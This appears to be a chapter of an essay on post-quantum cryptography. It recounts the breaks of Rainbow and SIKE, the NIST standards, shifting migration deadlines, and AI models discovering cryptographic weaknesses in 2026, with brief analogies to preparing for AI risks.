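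Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to recover a Rainbow secret key. The attacker picks a random vector, which yields 64 linear equations, and uses them to eliminate 64 of the 96 variables. A computer then tries to solve the remaining system. This works about one time in 15, when part of the secret key satisfies the linear equations. Each attempt took about three and a half hours on a standard laptop, so recovering a key took 53 hours on average. According to an IBM Research article with the same title, people had expected Rainbow to be so secure that a billion computers, each performing a billion operations a second since the universe began, would still not have broken it.

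The 53-hour figure was for the weakest version of Rainbow from the second round. Beullens estimated that breaking its counterpart in the final round would take about 256 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop, which is still far too weak to use. The stronger versions also lost security but still could not be broken in practice. Rainbow's designers could have enlarged the keys, but the scheme would then have lost its advantage over plain Oil and Vinegar.

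There had been warnings about Rainbow. Researchers had attacked it and its predecessors in the early 2000s, but progress seemed to stall after 2008. Beullens credits NIST's competition with reviving the work. The Rainbow team strengthened the system slightly for the third round in response to better attacks. Beullens's earlier attack then made the weakest version about a million times easier to break, though the team argued that it still met NIST's requirements. An attack in the third round also severely weakened GeMSS, another system built on quadratic equations.

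### SIKE

SIKE was among the four candidates NIST kept for further study in July 2022. It used elliptic curves, but in a way Shor's algorithm does not break. Each party started from a public curve and followed a secret chain of maps, called isogenies, to another curve. Finding the chain from the first and last curves seemed hard even for a quantum computer. To arrive at the same key, however, each party also had to publish where the secret maps sent certain points.

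Cryptographers knew that these extra points might be a weakness. Alagic and colleagues discussed attacks that used the points against variants of the method, but reported no impact on SIKE itself. They called SIKE promising but still relatively new and in need of study. The underlying method dated from 2011, according to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023).

By then, Castryck and Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, had broken SIKE. They combined the published points with the mathematician Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about pairs of elliptic curves. On 30 July 2022, 25 days after SIKE advanced, a user called Doge Protocol alerted NIST's public forum to their paper (*Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Their code had recovered a key for SIKE's weakest proposed version in 62 minutes on a single processor core. Improved code later needed about ten minutes.

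Larger keys gave little protection. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours to break the three stronger versions of SIKE. The code also took less than five minutes to solve a smaller puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

Others could check the result quickly because the attackers had published their code. The security firm NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes a version that runs on free mathematical software, and *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports that a second team independently discovered such an attack. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure and advised people to stop using it.

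Anyone who had replaced RSA with SIKE alone would have given up protection against today's attackers to guard against a future one. The hybrid encryption Buhrman recommended avoids this danger by keeping RSA in place. An early defence against AI risks could also do harm if people dropped other precautions in favour of it. It may not be possible to keep the old safeguard alongside the new one.

### The standards and their backups

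NIST published the first three standards on 13 August 2024 and encouraged administrators to begin switching to them (NIST, 2024). Each is a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). These standards set rules for US government systems, and companies may also adopt them.

| Algorithm | Name in the competition | Purpose | Mathematical basis | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Kyber | Agreeing on a key | Structured lattices | Published as FIPS 203 |
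| ML-DSA | Dilithium | Signatures | Structured lattices | Published as FIPS 204 |
| SLH-DSA | SPHINCS+ | Signatures | Hash functions | Published as FIPS 205 |
| FN-DSA | Falcon | Signatures | Structured lattices | FIPS 206 in development |
| HQC | HQC | Agreeing on a key | Error-correcting codes | Selected in March 2025 |

ML-DSA is the recommended signature for general use. Falcon's signatures are small enough to fit in a single internet packet, but its more complicated arithmetic makes programming errors more likely. Schneier reported in *NIST Releases First Post-Quantum Encryption Algorithms* (2024) that Falcon's standard was due later that year. More than two years later it was still in development, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a web page the agency keeps up to date.

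NIST did not want to depend entirely on lattices, so it also chose SLH-DSA as a fallback, despite its slow signing and signatures of about eight kilobytes or more. SLH-DSA develops Merkle's idea from 1979 and is secure as long as its hash function is.

HQC plays the same role for encryption. NIST described it as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM. NIST had more confidence in HQC's security than in BIKE's, another code-based candidate (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025, *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). It chose HQC even though its encrypted messages are about three times as large as BIKE's.

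### Feedback without a quantum computer

The competition produced much of the feedback that Berger's criteria treat as scarce. It had a precise, accepted definition of security, which made failure hard to deny. Once a program could recover SIKE's secret keys, SIKE was clearly insecure. AI researchers have no comparably precise and accepted definition of a safe system, so a developer can more easily dismiss a failed test as unrepresentative.

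Researchers could also check candidates against Shor's and Grover's algorithms on paper. They worked out that known quantum methods speed up the best attacks on the code-based candidates by no more than Grover's algorithm speeds up a key search.

People also had reasons to look for flaws. Beullens won the award for best early-career paper at Crypto 2022, a leading conference, and SIKE's supporters had offered cash prizes. The revival of work on Rainbow suggests that the amount of feedback depended partly on how people organised the search for flaws. Those preparing for AI could also pay outsiders to break proposed safeguards and publish the results. They would still have to test those safeguards on today's systems, whereas Beullens attacked the same algorithm that people would have used to defend against a quantum computer.

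The candidates drew on several branches of mathematics, so the attacks that broke Rainbow and SIKE did not weaken the lattice and hash-based systems. This protection is incomplete because three of the four algorithms chosen in 2022 use structured lattices, and a single discovery could weaken all three.

Surviving attack is evidence of security, but not proof. Rainbow lasted about 17 years before being broken, and SIKE's underlying method lasted 11. IBM Research concluded that powerful attacks can go unnoticed for many years. Surviving attack is probably even weaker evidence of security against a new quantum algorithm of the kind a researcher warned about in 2010, because nobody can yet run such algorithms at scale.

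NIST plans to review ML-KEM formally every five years, and sooner if someone finds a serious weakness. It has also kept looking for signatures that do not rely on structured lattices. In May 2026 it moved nine more candidates forward (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). One was Oil and Vinegar, the older and simpler system that Rainbow's designers had tried to improve on.

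## Deployment, nearer deadlines and AI codebreaking, 2024–2026

Before NIST had finished the new algorithms, the US government set a target date for installing them. A 2022 presidential memorandum set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk from federal systems as feasible by 2035. In July 2024 the White House estimated that the work would cost about $7.1 billion over the next decade, not counting national security systems. That November NIST published draft dates for retiring the old algorithms. Under the draft, NIST would discourage 2,048-bit RSA and comparably weak elliptic curves after 2030, and forbid RSA and elliptic curves of every size after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also chose 2035, and laid out three phases for the migration in *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*.

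Some of these deadlines moved earlier in 2026. In March, Google moved its recommended deadline to 2029, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires federal agencies to use PQC in their most important systems for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The White House budget director, Vought (2026), kept the 2035 deadline for the remaining systems in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, although Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the whole federal deadline had moved to 2030.

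### How far the migration has got

Web browsing is well ahead of these schedules. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, reported that more than half of the human traffic reaching it used post-quantum key exchange. Key exchange is the step in which the browser and the site agree on a symmetric key. The figure covers only the link between the visitor and Cloudflare, and the onward link to the website's own server may still use older methods.

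Key exchange moved quickly because browsers and servers already negotiate their methods at the start of each connection. A new browser offers both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-KEM key. If the server supports both, the two sides derive two secrets and combine them, which is the hybrid encryption Buhrman recommended in 2014. Otherwise they use the old method and the page still loads. A few companies that make browsers and run large networks could protect most people through routine updates, and each connection became safer as soon as it was upgraded.

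Signatures offer no such gradual benefit. A website may get a post-quantum certificate, but an attacker who can forge the old kind can still impersonate it to any device that accepts old certificates. Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable "anchors" remain. Somebody eventually has to switch off the old signatures, which cuts off every device that cannot check the new ones. The size of the new signatures is another obstacle. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420, and a browser usually checks several signatures when it opens a site.

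Hardware is even slower to change, because manufacturers often build the key that checks software updates into a chip, where no later update can change it. In December 2026, the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Vought noted that agencies had already identified some older civilian systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, and he told agencies to prioritize replacing or shutting down any that could not support PQC.

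In 2020 the political scientist Jon Lindsay expected defences against quantum computers to be in place long before the threat arrived. He was right that cryptographers would have replacements ready in time, but under the current US plan a lower-priority federal system could still be using RSA in 2034. By the end of 2026, quantum computers were also no longer the only threat to the old cryptography.

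### Why the deadlines moved

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break RSA encryption fell sharply. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, cut the estimate to under a million. He again assumed hardware that makes one error per thousand operations, so the whole reduction came from better methods. He replaced exact arithmetic on very long numbers with approximate arithmetic on short ones, and packed idle qubits more tightly. The attack would take up to a week instead of eight hours, but the delay would matter little to an attacker who had already waited years to read a message.

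Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break public-key cryptography kept falling in 2026. In February the Australian startup Iceberg Quantum published a design that would break the same RSA key with fewer than 100,000 qubits, though it needs more complicated connections between them. In March Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve within minutes. Nobody had built a bigger machine to get these results, but they shortened z, the time until a CRQC in Mosca's inequality, because a smaller machine would now be enough.

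Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, took the new estimates as a reason to hurry. In his essay on quantum timelines, he argued that defenders should ask whether they could be sure that no CRQC would exist by 2030. Hardly anyone could be, and the work takes years, so he wanted engineers to install the signatures already available.

Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had argued for more patience in a December 2025 article for the investment firm a16z crypto. He considered a CRQC in the 2020s very unlikely and complained that companies' announcements overstated their progress. He agreed that people should already be using hybrid encryption to protect against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, but he thought signatures could wait. The new signatures are larger and slower, and their code is less mature, so a hasty switch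 could introduce bugs that attackers can exploit today without a quantum computer. An early adopter might also commit to a system that later fails, as Rainbow and SIKE did.

a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, which rely heavily on elliptic-curve signatures and would pay a good deal to replace them, so it has an interest in calm. Thaler's point about bugs does not depend on that interest, and the failures he cited were real. But his case for waiting assumed that forging an elliptic-curve signature would take a quantum computer. Twelve months later there was some reason to doubt this.

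### Published attacks on lattices

In July 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature schemes, much as the cryptographer Ward Beullens had earlier found one on Rainbow. HAWK is based on lattices, but it relies on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another, which is a different problem from the one behind ML-KEM.

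On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by an unreleased version of Claude. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth presents a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards use. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than the running time of an exponential attack. A computer has checked the proofs.

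An attack like this can be a major advance in theory and still be useless against real keys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2 to the power n/4 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is far worse. At n = 32,768, the new attack is faster, taking 2³³⁷⁵ steps instead of 2⁸¹⁹², but nobody uses keys that large, and neither attack could be completed at that size.

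Outside cryptographers judged Anthropic's attack in much the same way. According to Sabin, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel, found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to PQC. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards. Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences for current systems, but said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

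The result is uncomfortable because it recalls the 2010 warning of a "Shor, part II". Anthropic's algorithm is much weaker than Shor's, but an AI model made progress on a question that people had put little effort into, and other models can now build on that work.

### The undisclosed discoveries

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA disclosed that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle announced support for a faster transition (Paoletto, *Tech Giants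 Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British and Australian agencies joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

The agencies were referring to weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI described in a joint statement on 5 December, not to the lattice papers. Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results.

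Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. According to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, they have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked AI companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

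Outsiders have tried to work out which systems are affected. Valsorda noticed that the NSA told operators to look for several methods, including the most widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, but accepted RSA and a larger curve as temporary substitutes. He inferred that someone had seriously weakened the 256-bit curves. He also thought the attack must run on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a machine to run it on. Matishak and Martin caution that none of the listed methods was approved for national security systems in the first place, so the NSA may simply have been repeating its existing rules.

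Valsorda's reading has some support. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a source Schneier considers reliable told him that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

"Broken" has a technical meaning here. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. If someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, even though nobody could run the attack in practice. So Schneier's report does not contradict the official assurances, or the experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

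Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. Outsiders could run the code that broke SIKE, but as Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details of the new discoveries are sworn to secrecy. Researchers have good reasons not to publish a working attack on systems that billions of people use, but a hospital deciding how much to spend on an emergency upgrade has to rely on hints from people who may or may not have inside knowledge.

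Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. In 2015, Koblitz and Menezes doubted a similar rumour, partly because of the Snowden documents. Soghoian points out that those documents revealed very little about codebreaking of any kind. This weakens their argument but is not evidence for the rumour.

### Ready for a different threat

If the undisclosed attacks do affect elliptic curves, the world is fortunate to have replacements. In 2024, Trail of Bits argued for the new standards partly because RSA and elliptic curves depend on closely related problems, so a single mathematical advance could endanger nearly all public-key cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly explained that the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

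The timing mattered as much as the mathematics, because NIST took nearly eight years to produce its first standards. VandeHei dates the private talks between the AI companies and the government to the summer of 2026. If cryptographers had waited for a quantum computer before starting, the NSA would have had no replacement to recommend.

Hybrid encryption has also had an unexpected benefit. Engineers kept the elliptic curve alongside ML-KEM in case the new algorithm failed, as SIKE had. If the curve is now the weaker half, ML-KEM still protects the connection. The NSA had long discouraged hybrids, but its December guidance allows the common hybrid. Valsorda took this as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency was in.

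None of this protects messages sent before the switch. An eavesdropper who recorded them may not have to wait for a quantum computer, and Valsorda warned that older connections could become readable much sooner than anyone had planned.

The replacements are not necessarily safe from AI. Their designers planned for quantum computers and human codebreakers, and much of the confidence in lattices comes from years of failed attacks by capable people. AI models may do a comparable amount of work in far less time. Valsorda found Anthropic's papers reassuring because they suggest that the AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that the reported attack is the best they have found. That is a fair reading for now, but the models used to search for attacks are improving quickly.

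On the public evidence, the old systems are at greater risk than the new ones. Governments want people to stop using elliptic curves as soon as they can, while the published lattice attack would require more computing resources than attacks that were already impractical. One more paper could change this assessment, and HQC, the backup for ML-KEM, is not ready.

This complicates the view Willison quoted, that AI's codebreaking has come at the best possible time. Finding a flaw in HAWK before people use it is better than finding it afterwards, but companies are already building ML-KEM and ML-DSA into equipment that will last for decades. A serious flaw found in 2030 would force them to migrate again. The NSA and Vought therefore asked for crypto-agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. Vought's recommendations include naming the algorithm in a settings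 file instead of fixing it in the program, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for new software.

### Whether AI can speed up the migration

AI has made migration more urgent, but it might also make it faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Migration involves searching millions of lines of code for vulnerable algorithms, replacing them and testing the result, and much of this work is tedious and well suited to software. Vought told agencies that manual methods were often insufficient for finding and managing their cryptography, and encouraged them to automate. AI agents that can read and rewrite code could plausibly go further than the scanning tools he described. If so, y, the migration time in Mosca's inequality, would shrink along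 with z. People who favour deferring AI safety work similarly expect AI to shorten that work.

Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of Y2K without the years of planning and testing that preceded Y2K. He expects a rushed migration to cost more and to knock important systems offline. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks that people are reading too much into the advisories and that the switch is a strategic priority, not an emergency. But NIST wants organisations to accelerate "aggressively", and Soghoian says it will soon replace its proposed retirement dates with earlier ones.

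The answer probably differs across the migration. AI can help most where an organisation controls its software and can update it at will, as an AI company usually can. It does much less for a power station whose controllers have the old algorithm built into their chips, or for a website that cannot drop its old certificate until its visitors' devices accept a new one. Official testing also takes time, and Trump's June order gave NIST 180 days to revise its process for validating cryptographic products to speed up approvals. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but advised most others to take a measured approach and keep improving their general security.
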